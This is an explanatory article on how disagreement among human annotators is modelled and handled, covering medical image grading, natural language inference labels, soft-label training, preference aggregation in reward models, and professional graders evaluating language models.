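Suppose Ana is right 90% of the time, Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time, and half of all images show disease. Ana says "disease" and the other two say "healthy". The probability that the image shows disease, Ana is right and the other two are wrong is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.072. The probability that the image shows no disease, Ana is wrong and the other two are right is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018. The chance of disease given their answers is therefore 0.072 / (0.072 + 0.018), or 80%, even though the majority said "healthy".

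In the second step, Ana gets credit for 0.8 of a right answer on this image, and Ben and Carl get 0.2 each. Adding up each grader's credit over all the images and dividing by the number of images gives a new estimate of how often that grader is right. (The full method keeps separate error rates for healthy and diseased images.)

We can work out who is reliable from how often the graders agree. Ana and Ben agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time. Ana and Carl also agree 58% of the time, but Ben and Carl agree only 52% of the time. If the graders make their mistakes independently and do better than chance, these three percentages alone show that Ana is right 90% of the time and the others 60%. With these accuracies, it is always best to follow Ana. The majority vote is right on only 79% of images.

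The method fails badly if graders make the same mistakes. Suppose Ben and Carl had the same teacher and always give the same answer, though each is still right only 60% of the time. They agree with each other on every image and with Ana on 58%. If the graders' mistakes were independent, those figures would mean that Ben and Carl are never wrong and that Ana is right 58% of the time. The method would therefore accept every answer from the two worse graders and give the best grader's answers no weight.

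Difficult images can cause a milder version of the same problem, because a blurred photograph makes everyone more likely to err at once. *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) points out that the model has no term for how hard an item is. The repeated steps can also settle on a local maximum, a solution that no small change would improve, even though a very different one might fit better. *Ensemble learning using individual neonatal data for seizure detection* (2022) notes this problem and uses the method to combine the outputs of several programs rather than people.

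The method also assumes that each image has one true answer. If two specialists limit macular edema to one disc diameter and a third allows two, the calculation will probably attribute the third specialist's different grades to a high error rate. More photographs would make that estimate more precise but would not show which rule is better for patients.

### A separate model for each doctor

Guan and colleagues trained a program to predict how individual doctors would grade retinal photographs, rather than the usual approach of predicting the doctors' average opinion. They had 126,522 photographs and grades from 54 doctors, most of whom had seen only a small fraction of the images. The program analysed each photograph once and then made 31 predictions, one for each of the 30 doctors who had graded at least 1,000 images and one for everyone else combined. For a new photograph, it averaged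 these predictions.

A further version of the program learned how much weight to give each simulated doctor. For each photograph, it combined the predictions of the simulated doctors whose real counterparts hadn't graded it, and adjusted the weights so that the result better matched the grades from the doctors who had. A simulated doctor with unusual mistakes could get extra weight, because its predictions helped to correct the others.

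The researchers tested the versions on 3,547 photographs that three retina specialists had graded and discussed until they agreed.

| How the program learned from the doctors | Wrong grades |
|---|---|
| Average opinion | 23.83% |
| Labels re-estimated from each doctor's reliability | 23.74% |
| Each doctor separately, equal weights | 21.86% |
| Each doctor separately, learned weights | 20.58% |
| Each doctor separately, weights that vary by photograph | 20.63% |

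Re-estimating the labels with a later method related to Dawid and Skene's hardly helped. Modelling each doctor separately and weighting them removed about one in seven of the errors. For the simpler question of whether the disease was moderate or worse, the error rate fell from 9.92% to 9.07%. The record of who gave which grade was therefore useful, and it is lost when a dataset stores only the final label.

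A program can also become more accurate than the people who labelled its training data. Guan and colleagues showed this with pictures of handwritten digits, whose correct labels they knew. A program trained on correct labels misread 1.01% of new digits. The error rate rose to 2.29% when they changed half of the training labels to random wrong ones, and to 8.23% when they changed 80%. The wrong labels were spread over nine other digits, so the correct label was still the most common one for each digit.

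Doctors' mistakes are not purely random. When the majority of the ophthalmologists missed a microaneurysm, their grade was nearly always too mild. A program can average out mistakes that go in different directions, but if most of the doctors who label its training images overlook the same sign, it will learn to overlook it too.

### When several diagnoses are defensible

Skin conditions are harder to label than retinas because there are far more possible diagnoses, and they often can't be told apart from a photograph. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) studied a dataset with 419 conditions. Each dermatologist listed possible diagnoses in order of how likely they seemed.

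In one case, six dermatologists looked at pictures of the same growth and ranked possible diagnoses. Four listed haemangioma, a harmless cluster of blood vessels, and five listed melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Earlier studies turned such lists into one label by giving each diagnosis 1 point for a first place, 1/2 for a second and 1/3 for a third. If tied diagnoses each get full points, haemangioma scores 3.5 and melanoma 3.33, so the label is haemangioma. The label would have been melanoma if one dermatologist had swapped her second and third choices.

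Suppose two programs each suggest three diagnoses for this patient. Both lists include haemangioma, but only Program B's includes melanoma. If haemangioma is the official answer, both programs get full marks, although Program A left out melanoma, which five of the six dermatologists raised.

Stutz and colleagues replace the single label with a range of plausible ones. They use a statistical model to generate 1,000 sets of probabilities for the conditions from the dermatologists' lists. The sets vary more if the researchers assume the dermatologists are less reliable. A program's score on a case is the share of these sets whose most probable diagnosis is on the program's list. In the example, Program A scores 70% and Program B 100%. With a different statistical model, the programs score 52% and 99%.

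The most probable diagnosis was significantly uncertain for at least a quarter of the cases in the dataset. A program's accuracy could vary by up to 4% depending on which plausible labels were treated as the truth, and that could easily be larger than the difference between two competing programs. Programs typically looked more accurate when scored against the usual single labels than under the new method.

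The researchers also compared four programs on whether they could name exactly the two or three most plausible diagnoses. Scores dropped sharply, partly because the task was harder, and the programs' ranking changed. A developer who chose a program by the usual measure might have picked one whose second and third suggestions were poor.

Grouping the conditions by risk didn't remove the problem. Most cases had some evidence for more than one risk level, including the growth that might be a haemangioma or a melanoma. A hospital that wants to know a program's accuracy on high-risk patients first has to decide which patients those are.

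These results depend on a number that represents how much the researchers trust the dermatologists. There is no agreed way to set it, so they report results for a range of values. Their model uses only the dermatologists' lists, not the image, so it can't easily distinguish a careless label from an ambiguous image.

### How much of the disagreement is error

To find out why dermatologists had disagreed, Stutz and colleagues discussed some of the most uncertain cases with two other dermatologists. They attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a little to mistakes. The exercise was informal, but the finding makes sense, since dermatologists grading images can't ask questions, touch the skin or take a sample, as they could in a clinic.

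Other evidence suggests that mistakes and lack of skill play a bigger role. Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*, used software to find suspicious images in six skin datasets, had several dermatologists check them, and found label errors, irrelevant images and near-duplicates. In *Human expertise or artificial intelligence?*, a 2026 study of nail disorders, agreement rose with experience. On a scale similar to kappa that gave credit for listing the right diagnosis among the possibilities, residents scored 0.57, board-certified dermatologists 0.74 and nail specialists 0.92. The residents' score is imprecise (confidence interval 0.29 to 0.84), but if the images alone caused the disagreement, specialists should have disagreed about as much as residents.

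*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) argues that correctness in medical AI is plural and depends on context, and that a system is right only if it is suitably uncertain about ambiguous cases. For the growth that divided the six dermatologists, the most useful output would probably be "haemangioma or melanoma, take a biopsy". The patient has only one of the two, but several diagnoses are defensible because the photograph leaves out information. The doctors' disagreement is a good reason to get more.

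### Comparing a program with doctors who disagree

Uncertain labels also make it hard to say whether a program is as good as a doctor. According to *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026), experts can almost never score highly unless the right answers are highly certain, and when certainty is low they may score no better than someone labelling at random. Suppose every case has two possible diagnoses and the majority opinion counts as correct. If 95% of doctors share that opinion on each case, a typical doctor scores 95%. If only 55% do, she scores 55%, and matching her score is weak evidence of a program's skill because a coin toss would score 50%.

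A fair comparison must also avoid grading doctors against their own opinions. If three dermatologists decide the official answer together, each has an advantage over the program because her own opinion helped decide that answer. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) avoids this by leaving out one dermatologist at a time and scoring both her and the AI models against the other two.

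This requires knowing which dermatologist gave which diagnosis. The researchers could reconstruct this from the public data for only 78 of the 318 cases that all three dermatologists had found clear enough to judge. Those 78 had more diagnoses per case and lower confidence than the rest, so results from them may not apply to easier cases.

### Checking the labels against a biopsy

A test that doesn't depend on the image can reveal mistakes that all the graders share. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, published in 2026, examined skin images that both neural networks and dermatologists tended to get wrong. The researchers could trace the source of the label for 254 of these images, and laboratory examination of the tissue had confirmed 245 of those labels. A panel labelling these images by eye would often have made the same mistakes as the networks.

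But pathologists also have to interpret what they see under the microscope. In the 2025 paper *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, eight expert pathologists examined samples from 792 suspected melanomas, and all eight agreed on only 424 (54%). They disagreed particularly often about early melanomas.

*An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens*, also from 2025, tested a program that distinguishes a common skin cancer from a harmless wart. Six specialists in skin pathology reviewed the 73 test cases. They all agreed on 43 and split evenly on five. In four cases the original label was cancer, but most of the specialists thought the growth was a wart. If the program called one of those four a wart, it would be wrong by the original label but right by the panel's vote.

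## Annotators who disagree about what a sentence implies

When annotators disagree about what a sentence implies, no laboratory test can show who is right, as a biopsy sometimes can when dermatologists disagree. Researchers study disagreement about meaning with a task called natural language inference. Annotators read two sentences, assume the first is true, and say whether the second follows from it (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or is left open by it (neutral). Developers use the labelled pairs to train and test language software.

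One real pair of sentences is about preprints, the advertising inserts in newspapers. According to the first sentence, marginal costs are very low, so a newspaper might charge as little as 5 or 6 cents for each one. The second is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5." Between them, four annotators gave all three possible answers. Two chose neutral because the first sentence gives a lowest price but no highest one. One chose contradiction because 5 or 6 cents isn't $5. The fourth chose entailment and explained this choice with the words "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper", which looks like a misreading.

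Neutral is the right label in strict logic. But contradiction is easier to defend than it first appears, because someone who says a thing might cost as little as 5 cents rarely means it might also cost a hundred times as much.

### Disagreement that persists with more ratings

If annotators disagreed only because of random slips, collecting more answers would reveal a single answer with some scatter around it. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, tested this on 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets. They asked 50 people to rate each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After removing 14 people whose ratings were out of line with everyone else's and 37 who had given too few usable ratings, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

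Ratings should have a single peak if they vary only because of random slips around one true answer, and two peaks if people understand the pair in two different ways. For each pair, the researchers set aside ten ratings, fitted a single-peak model and a model that could use several peaks to the rest, and checked which better predicted the ten. Testing on ratings that were set aside matters because a model with more peaks can always fit the ratings it was fitted to, even if the extra peaks are only noise.

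For most pairs, the two models did equally well. Where they differed, the model with several peaks nearly always did better, so the extra peaks also appeared in ratings it hadn't seen. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski conclude that disagreement often isn't noise, because it persisted when they collected more ratings and when they varied how much context people saw.

Two peaks show that people consistently read a pair in different ways, but not that both readings are valid. The researchers kept their instructions brief because they wanted to know how people draw inferences without detailed guidance. Stricter instructions might have removed some of the disagreement.

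### Asking annotators to check their own labels

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, developed a way to separate errors from valid variation:

1. Four annotators independently labelled 500 pairs. They could choose more than one label for a pair, and they wrote a one-sentence explanation for each.
2. At least a month later, they saw all the labels and explanations for each pair, including their own, without names. They judged whether each explanation made sense for its label.
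3. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own explanation.

In the preprints example, all four annotators rejected the explanation for entailment, including the one who had written it. All four accepted both explanations for neutral. The annotator who had chosen contradiction now rejected it, although two of the others found it reasonable. Under the researchers' rule, neutral is the only valid label for this pair.

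Some errors were obvious slips. In another pair, about whether the Jesuits' presence in Asia had helped to convert local people, one annotator chose both contradiction and entailment. The annotator explained the entailment label by writing that the speaker "does not understand", which has nothing to do with either sentence. All four annotators rejected that explanation in the second round.

The table shows how the results change if an explanation counts as valid only when at least two of the other three annotators accept it. The agreement score is Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can handle several annotators and more than one label per item.

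| | All labels | Accepted by the person who gave them | Accepted by most of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different labels across the 500 pairs | 878 | 749 | 642 |
| Share of labels rejected | – | 14.7% | 26.9% |
| Pairs with at least one rejected explanation | – | 188 | 258 |
| Agreement between annotators | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Of the 878 labels, 129 were errors by the researchers' own rule. Much of the disagreement remained among the valid labels, which averaged 1.5 per pair. The error rate may differ in ordinary datasets because the researchers drew the 500 pairs from items on which earlier annotators had disagreed.

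The rule also depends on people recognising their own mistakes. A stubborn annotator can defend a bad label, and an unsure one can drop a good label after reading everyone else's explanations. The two ways of judging differed most on the neutral label. In 92 of the 153 cases where an explanation for neutral failed, its writer still accepted it and only the others rejected it. Those annotators may have been wrong, or they may have held a valid minority view.

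The procedure takes each annotator about 41 hours for 500 pairs, so Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether software could find the errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels by how likely they were to be wrong. Of the top 100, 47 were errors when the ranking used the other annotators' judgments, and 46 when it used GPT-4, a language model that was also given the explanations. Older methods, which track how a program learns each label during training, found no more than 24. Random choice would find about 15.

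Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, used the same data to check whether each annotator had consistent habits. They trained a program to guess which of the four had written an answer. It was right 57% of the time when it saw one label and explanation, and 96% when it saw the average of 50 answers by the same person. Random slips wouldn't produce this pattern, but an annotator could still be making the same mistake repeatedly, and the program may have recognised people partly by their writing style.

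### One correct label or several

Researchers who think each item has one correct label can appeal to logic, where one sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible situation where the first is. By that definition, the preprints pair has one answer, and an annotator can get it wrong like a sum. Widespread disagreement is then a sign that the instructions are vague or the annotators need more training. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski describe a 2005 proposal by Zaenen and colleagues to define the task more precisely, including how much general knowledge annotators should use. Retina specialists resolved many of their disputes similarly, by agreeing on stricter definitions of each grade.

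The best argument for keeping several labels starts from the definition language researchers adopted, under which one sentence follows from another if a typical reader would infer that it is most likely true. This makes the correct answer a fact about readers. If 60% of them draw the inference and 40% don't, a single label describes that fact badly. Training the annotators until they agree would show only that they had learned the manual, not how other people understand the sentence.

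Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued that disagreement often comes from real ambiguity in the item. Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation" in 2022 for differences between labels that are plausible rather than mistaken. The perspectivist school, which includes Federico Cabitza and colleagues, treats a set of labels as a sample of the opinions in a population. Xu and colleagues go further, arguing that developers should preserve variation for its own sake because it reflects the diversity of human values, whether or not it improves a program's performance.

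The two sides are partly answering different questions. The logical definition suits software that checks whether a conclusion follows from a contract's terms, while the definition based on readers suits software that predicts how people will understand a headline. When the purpose of the labels doesn't settle which definition to use, a statistical check from Chew and colleagues could help. It assesses whether annotators' answers look more like attempts at one shared truth or like a separate truth for each person.

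A serious objection to keeping every label is that it also keeps careless ones. In the Jesuit example, annotators gave four contradiction labels and one entailment label. A program trained on all five would learn that a reader has a 20% chance of answering entailment, although the only person who chose it later took it back. Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, find that much of the research on keeping disagreement treats all variation as meaningful. They also point out a circular argument in which researchers take disagreement as evidence that a task is subjective, then use that subjectivity to justify treating the disagreement as valid.

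Tiredness is one source of careless labels. Pastor and Oostdijk (2026), in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, asked annotators to find arguments with an unstated premise or conclusion in 1,482 tweets. The annotators reported that their work got noticeably worse after about two hours a day. Agreement between them ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 across batches, mostly because different people worked on different batches.

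One answer to the objection is to check whether annotators are careful and then keep their disagreements. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, did this with 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether comments in that dialect were sexist. The researchers hid 450 comments with clear answers among the others, and every annotator judged at least 95% of them correctly. When a comment reappeared in a later batch, annotators gave the same answer 93% of the time. Yet the three Moroccan annotators all judged the same comments, and the share each called sexist ranged from 33% to 55%. Carelessness is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The annotators probably disagreed about where sexism begins, which the clear-cut test comments couldn't reveal.

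### Separating carelessness from group differences

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a statistical model meant to remove unreliable labels while keeping systematic differences between groups. The model requires each annotator's group, such as their age band or gender. It assumes that each item has one correct label for each group, and that attentive annotators always give their own group's label. It also assumes that inattentive annotators choose according to some personal habit, such as always clicking "polite", and can be right only by luck.

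Let θ be the chance that an annotator is paying attention, and let ξ(*a*) be the chance that she picks label *a* when she isn't. If her group's correct label is *t*, the probability that she answers *a* is

θ + (1 − θ)ξ(*a*) if *a* = *t*, and (1 − θ)ξ(*a*) otherwise.

The correct labels and the values of θ and ξ are unknown at the start, so the model estimates them in alternating steps, as the Dawid-Skene method does.

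Suppose five people judge whether an email is polite. Three younger annotators say "polite" and two older ones say "impolite". Each is attentive 80% of the time and otherwise picks at random, so each gives their group's correct label with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Under a method that assumes one correct label for everyone, "polite" is nine times as likely as "impolite", and both older annotators' answers are attributed to inattention. NUTMEG estimates a separate label for each group. The older annotators' two matching answers make "impolite" 0.9² / 0.1² = 81 times as likely as "polite" to be their group's label, so the model keeps that label and doesn't rate them as less reliable.

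Ivey and colleagues first tested NUTMEG on simulated data in which they knew every group's true opinion. They created 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and gave each of 500 items five labels. As the groups disagreed on more items, the usual methods became much worse at recovering the minority's opinions, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. Its estimates of each annotator's reliability correlated at 0.81 with the truth, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar method that assumes one correct label per item.

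A model needs many more labels per item to learn the opinions of a small group. When the minority made up 30% of the annotators, five labels per item were enough to predict its opinions with 92% accuracy. When it made up 10%, the model would have needed more than 15, because many items had few or no labels from that group.

The researchers then used NUTMEG to prepare real data on politeness and offensiveness, with annotators grouped by gender, age, race or education. For politeness, programs trained on NUTMEG's labels predicted each group's answers better than programs trained on majority labels or on all the individual labels. For offensiveness, there was no significant difference. Ivey and colleagues think opinions about offensiveness didn't vary systematically between these groups. Some people objected to any vulgar word, for instance, while others accepted vulgar language in an encouraging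 message.

If the groups are badly chosen, the model can treat a real difference of opinion as carelessness. Suppose religious and secular annotators disagree about a joke, but the dataset records only gender, and 60% of both men and women find the joke offensive. The model allows one correct label for men and one for women, so it will probably assign "offensive" to both and treat the other 40% as careless, discarding their view as a majority vote would.

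Dividing people who agree into groups causes the opposite problem. If everyone thinks an email is polite but the only older annotator clicks the wrong button, the model would, with the numbers above, assign a 90% probability that older people find the email impolite. In the simulations, NUTMEG overestimated how often the groups disagreed when real disagreement was rare.

### How a program learns from disagreement

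Programs that classify text usually learn by reducing a number called the loss, which measures how far their predictions are from the labels. Suppose 60% of annotators say that one sentence follows from another, 40% say that it doesn't, and the program gives "follows" a probability of *q*. If the training data contain only the majority label, the standard loss for this item is

−ln *q*,

which gets smaller as *q* approaches 1. If the data contain the full distribution, the loss is

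−0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*),

which is smallest when *q* = 0.6.

| Probability the program gives to "follows" | Loss with the majority label | Loss with the full distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

A program trained on majority labels learns to assign nearly all the probability for this item to one label, just as it would if every annotator had agreed. Training on the full distribution of annotators' labels, which researchers call a soft label, penalizes that prediction heavily.

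The soft-label loss equals the average loss over all the answers, so a careless answer counts as much as a careful one. The choice of which labels to remove therefore affects what the program learns. For the preprints pair, the full set of answers gives a target of 50% neutral, 25% contradiction and 25% entailment. Keeping only the labels that were still accepted by the annotators who gave them makes the target 100% neutral. Keeping only those that most of the other annotators accepted makes it 67% neutral and 33% contradiction.

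A soft label records how many annotators disagreed but not which ones. Another approach predicts each annotator's answer separately, as Guan and colleagues did with eye doctors. Researchers can then combine these predictions into a distribution or compare them to see whose view differs.

Chen and colleagues extended this to explanations by training language models to imitate each VariErr annotator. They first trained the model on the annotator's own answers, then trained it to prefer those to other people's answers for the same pair, which they treated as valid but less typical of that annotator. Adding the second stage made the imitations easier to recognise. Simply showing a model 50 examples of someone's work was less reliable.

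### Results from training on disagreement

Accuracy against the majority label can't show whether a program has learned how people disagree. The Learning with Disagreements shared tasks, which are competitions for research teams, therefore also compare predictions with the full set of annotators' answers. Bazaid and Zubiaga describe the measures. For a yes-or-no question, the third task, held in 2025, used the Manhattan distance,

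2|*s* − *ŝ*|,

where *s* is the share of annotators who said yes and *ŝ* is the share that the program predicted. A program that is certain of "yes" on an item with a 60/40 split scores 0.8, and one that predicts 60% scores a perfect 0. The competitions also measure how often a program is wrong about individual annotators.

The choice of measure can change which program wins. In EXIST 2023, a separate competition on detecting sexism in tweets, the team that came first on single answers ranked 14th to 16th when the organisers scored predicted distributions.

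Some results favour soft labels. In a 2019 image-classification study cited by Gruber and colleagues, soft labels helped programs handle images unlike those in the training data. Pastor and Oostdijk found that soft labels raised accuracy in detecting incomplete arguments from 66.9% to 68.9%. But they tested on only 149 tweets, so the improvement amounts to about three tweets, and they call it preliminary. They also used a different loss function for the soft labels, which could explain part of the gain.

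Their soft labels also came from the Dawid-Skene method, which assumes that each item has one true label. A value of 70% therefore meant a 70% chance that the tweet contained an incomplete argument, not that 70% of readers would see one. The improvement is consistent with there being one right answer and with the view that training should reflect uncertainty about it.

Bazaid and Zubiaga compared training methods in more detail, training two Arabic language models on majority labels, soft labels or each annotator's answers. The method made no clear difference to how well the models predicted the majority's answer. Averaged over the three dialects, the Manhattan distance fell from 0.51 with majority labels to 0.49 with soft labels and 0.47 with separate predictions for each annotator. Making the same prediction for every comment would have given a distance of about 0.74. The change was statistically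 clear in only five of 16 comparisons, and in one of those the distance increased.

In most comparisons, soft labels brought predictions closer to the annotators' judgments when the annotators disagreed about a comment, but moved them further away when all three agreed. The models had become less certain in general, even about obvious insults, when only the disputed comments warranted it.

None of the models could reliably predict which comments people would disagree about. Given one disputed comment and one that everyone agreed on, the best model picked out the disputed one 67% of the time, compared with 59% for a simple program based only on the words in the comments. The researchers also asked GPT-5.6 Terra, a much larger general-purpose language model, the same question several times. Its answers varied, but on most of the test sets that variation predicted human disagreement no better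 than the simple program did.

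## Conflicting preferences in the training of language models

Developers train chatbots on a looser kind of judgment than the labels in the previous section. Annotators see two answers to the same request and choose the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. They then adjust the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. Researchers call this process reinforcement learning from human feedback.

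Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula. If answers A and B have scores *r*(A) and *r*(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

This is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%.

Suppose 60% of annotators choose A. The formula gives 60% when the gap is

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41.

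The gap is 0.41 whether everyone is nearly indifferent and would choose A six times out of ten, or 60% of people firmly want A and 40% firmly want B. In the first case it hardly matters which answer the chatbot gives, but in the second, giving everyone A disappoints two users in five. One answer per person can't distinguish the two cases. Asking each person twice would, because nearly indifferent people would repeat their first choice only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), while people with firm views would always repeat it.

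The next stage of training can turn a small majority among annotators into a much larger one in the model's answers. Developers usually limit how far the language model moves from its starting point, with a penalty of strength β. If 60% of annotators chose answer A over answer B, and the model started out giving the two equally often, then at the optimum of this training it gives A (0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β) times as often as B. With β at 0.1, that is about 58 times as often, so about 98% of users get A.

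Many datasets omit the 60% figure too. According to Xu and colleagues, the major public preference datasets either have one annotator per item or combine the answers into a single label.

### Hidden differences and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's choices but isn't available to the reward model. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of the chatbot's users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for poorer students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and harms the students who need it.

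Suppose the information reduces usefulness by 1 point for each of the 80% with high incomes and increases it by 20 points for each of the other 20%. The average benefit is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 points, but the information loses 80% of the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has.

They also prove that standard training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

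| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest score, although a majority prefers A to each of the others. If annotators had never seen C, A would have won. B may still be the better choice, because nobody ranks it last. But the winner depends partly on which other answers are in the data, and annotators can exploit this. If A's supporters falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win.

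The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can assign any scores. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that an election also has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast range of answers and changes as developers collect more data. The theorem is therefore a better guide to what can go wrong than to how a particular chatbot will behave.

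### Why annotators prefer different answers

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the individual judgments behind two datasets to measure how often annotators' preferences conflict. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, each pair judged by four annotators. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators rated each answer from 1 to 5. They counted a pair as split if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were split, or just over 30% of the two combined.

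The researchers read 100 split pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes of the splits. The percentages below cover seven of these causes and can add up to more than 100% because a pair could have several.

| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
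| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

For example, one user asked whether a gold or silver necklace made a better gift, and annotators had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Another user asked the chatbot to pretend to be a database server. One answer described the server's qualities, and the other displayed a command prompt for the user's input.

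Xu and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that annotation error accounts for fewer than 25% of the splits. The last row of the table counts mistakes in the chatbot's answers that some annotators missed or thought unimportant, not careless clicks by annotators. The researchers also had to infer the causes by reading the answers. If an annotator clicked at random and happened to pick the longer answer, the split would look like a disagreement about length. The study shows that most splits have a plausible reason, but not that the annotators had that reason in mind. VariErr is stronger evidence on that point because its annotators reviewed their own explanations.

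Zhang and colleagues then tested how reward models score pairs of answers on which annotators disagreed. For one model, trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings, the average gap between the two answers' scores was 1.57 points when annotators agreed, 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite answers, and 0.86 when most called the pair a tie. The model therefore treated strong disagreement more like agreement than like a tie.

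Training on every annotator's label didn't solve this. The researchers measured how often a model ranked a random pair of responses that annotators disagreed about as more divisive than a random pair they agreed about, where guessing would get 0.5. Models that give each response a single score got between 0.40 and 0.49, even when trained on all the individual labels. In theory, training on an evenly split pair should push its two scores together, but for a new pair the model has to predict the disagreement from the text alone.

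### How professionals grade language models

Professionals also disagree when they grade chatbots' answers in their own field. For HealthBench, a 2025 test of medical answers, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 grading criteria, according to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026). Its developers also had physicians judge whether answers met 34 shared criteria, and used those judgments to check an automated grader. By the developers' measure, physicians agreed with one another 55% to 75% of the time, about as often as the automated grader agreed with them.

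Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed 60,896 of these judgments made by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, each case being one answer judged on one criterion. They marked 77% of criteria as met, so two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance. Their actual agreement of 77.5% therefore gives a kappa of only about 0.36.

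Differences in strictness between physicians explain little of this. The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in grades, and the criterion being applied explained 15.8%. The other 81.8% depended on the particular case or was noise. Nobody graded the same case twice, so the data can't separate a considered disagreement from a slip. In 94% of cases there were exactly two graders, so there was no majority when they disagreed.

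The physicians disagreed more when information was missing than when the medicine was uncertain. Other physicians had already marked which conversations lacked context or were ambiguously worded, and which involved real medical uncertainty. The disagreement rate was 28.0% in the first group, 13.4% in the second, and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Physicians can apparently agree that an answer should admit that the evidence is unclear. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of it would remain even if the questions were clearer.

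OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. In Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), *GDPval*, professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which, and often took more than an hour over each comparison. Each grade was 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the expert's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two grades *H*₁ and *H*₂ is

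1 − |*H*₁ − *H*₂|,

so a tie and a clear preference count as half agreement. The average was 71%, compared with 66% between the automated grader and the professionals. If every grader had chosen a winner by tossing a coin, the average would have been 50%.

GDPval deals with disagreement by averaging. Three professionals graded each of three attempts at a task, and the researchers combined the results into a win rate. The best model in the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. As with the 60% preference, this rate could mean that the model was clearly good enough at about half the tasks, or that graders were divided on nearly all of them. GDPval also kept the graders' detailed justifications, which Patwardhan and colleagues used to find out why models lost. Most often, the models hadn't fully followed the instructions.

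Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easier to tell from an expert's. Borgohain and Mariathas similarly found that physicians agreed about clearly good or bad answers and disagreed about borderline ones, though this result partly follows from their measure. Graders may therefore disagree more as models approach professional quality.

Shared criteria can raise agreement considerably. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), graders who used the same rubric, or list of criteria, gave scores that had a correlation of 0.986. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three graders wrote their own rubrics, and their scores on one case ranged from 0% to 100%. But a shared rubric doesn't always produce high agreement. In *FinTrace* (2026), annotators rated financial answers from 1 to 5 on criteria that experts had helped to draft, and their agreement on the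 quality of the final answer was 0.567 on a scale like kappa.

High agreement on a rubric also doesn't show that the rubric measures quality. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 51 lawyers evaluated legal documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. When the lawyers chose the better of two documents, they picked the one with the higher intended quality 66.9% of the time. When they scored documents with an expert-written rubric, their scores ranked that document first only 54.2% of the time, and the work took more than twice as long.

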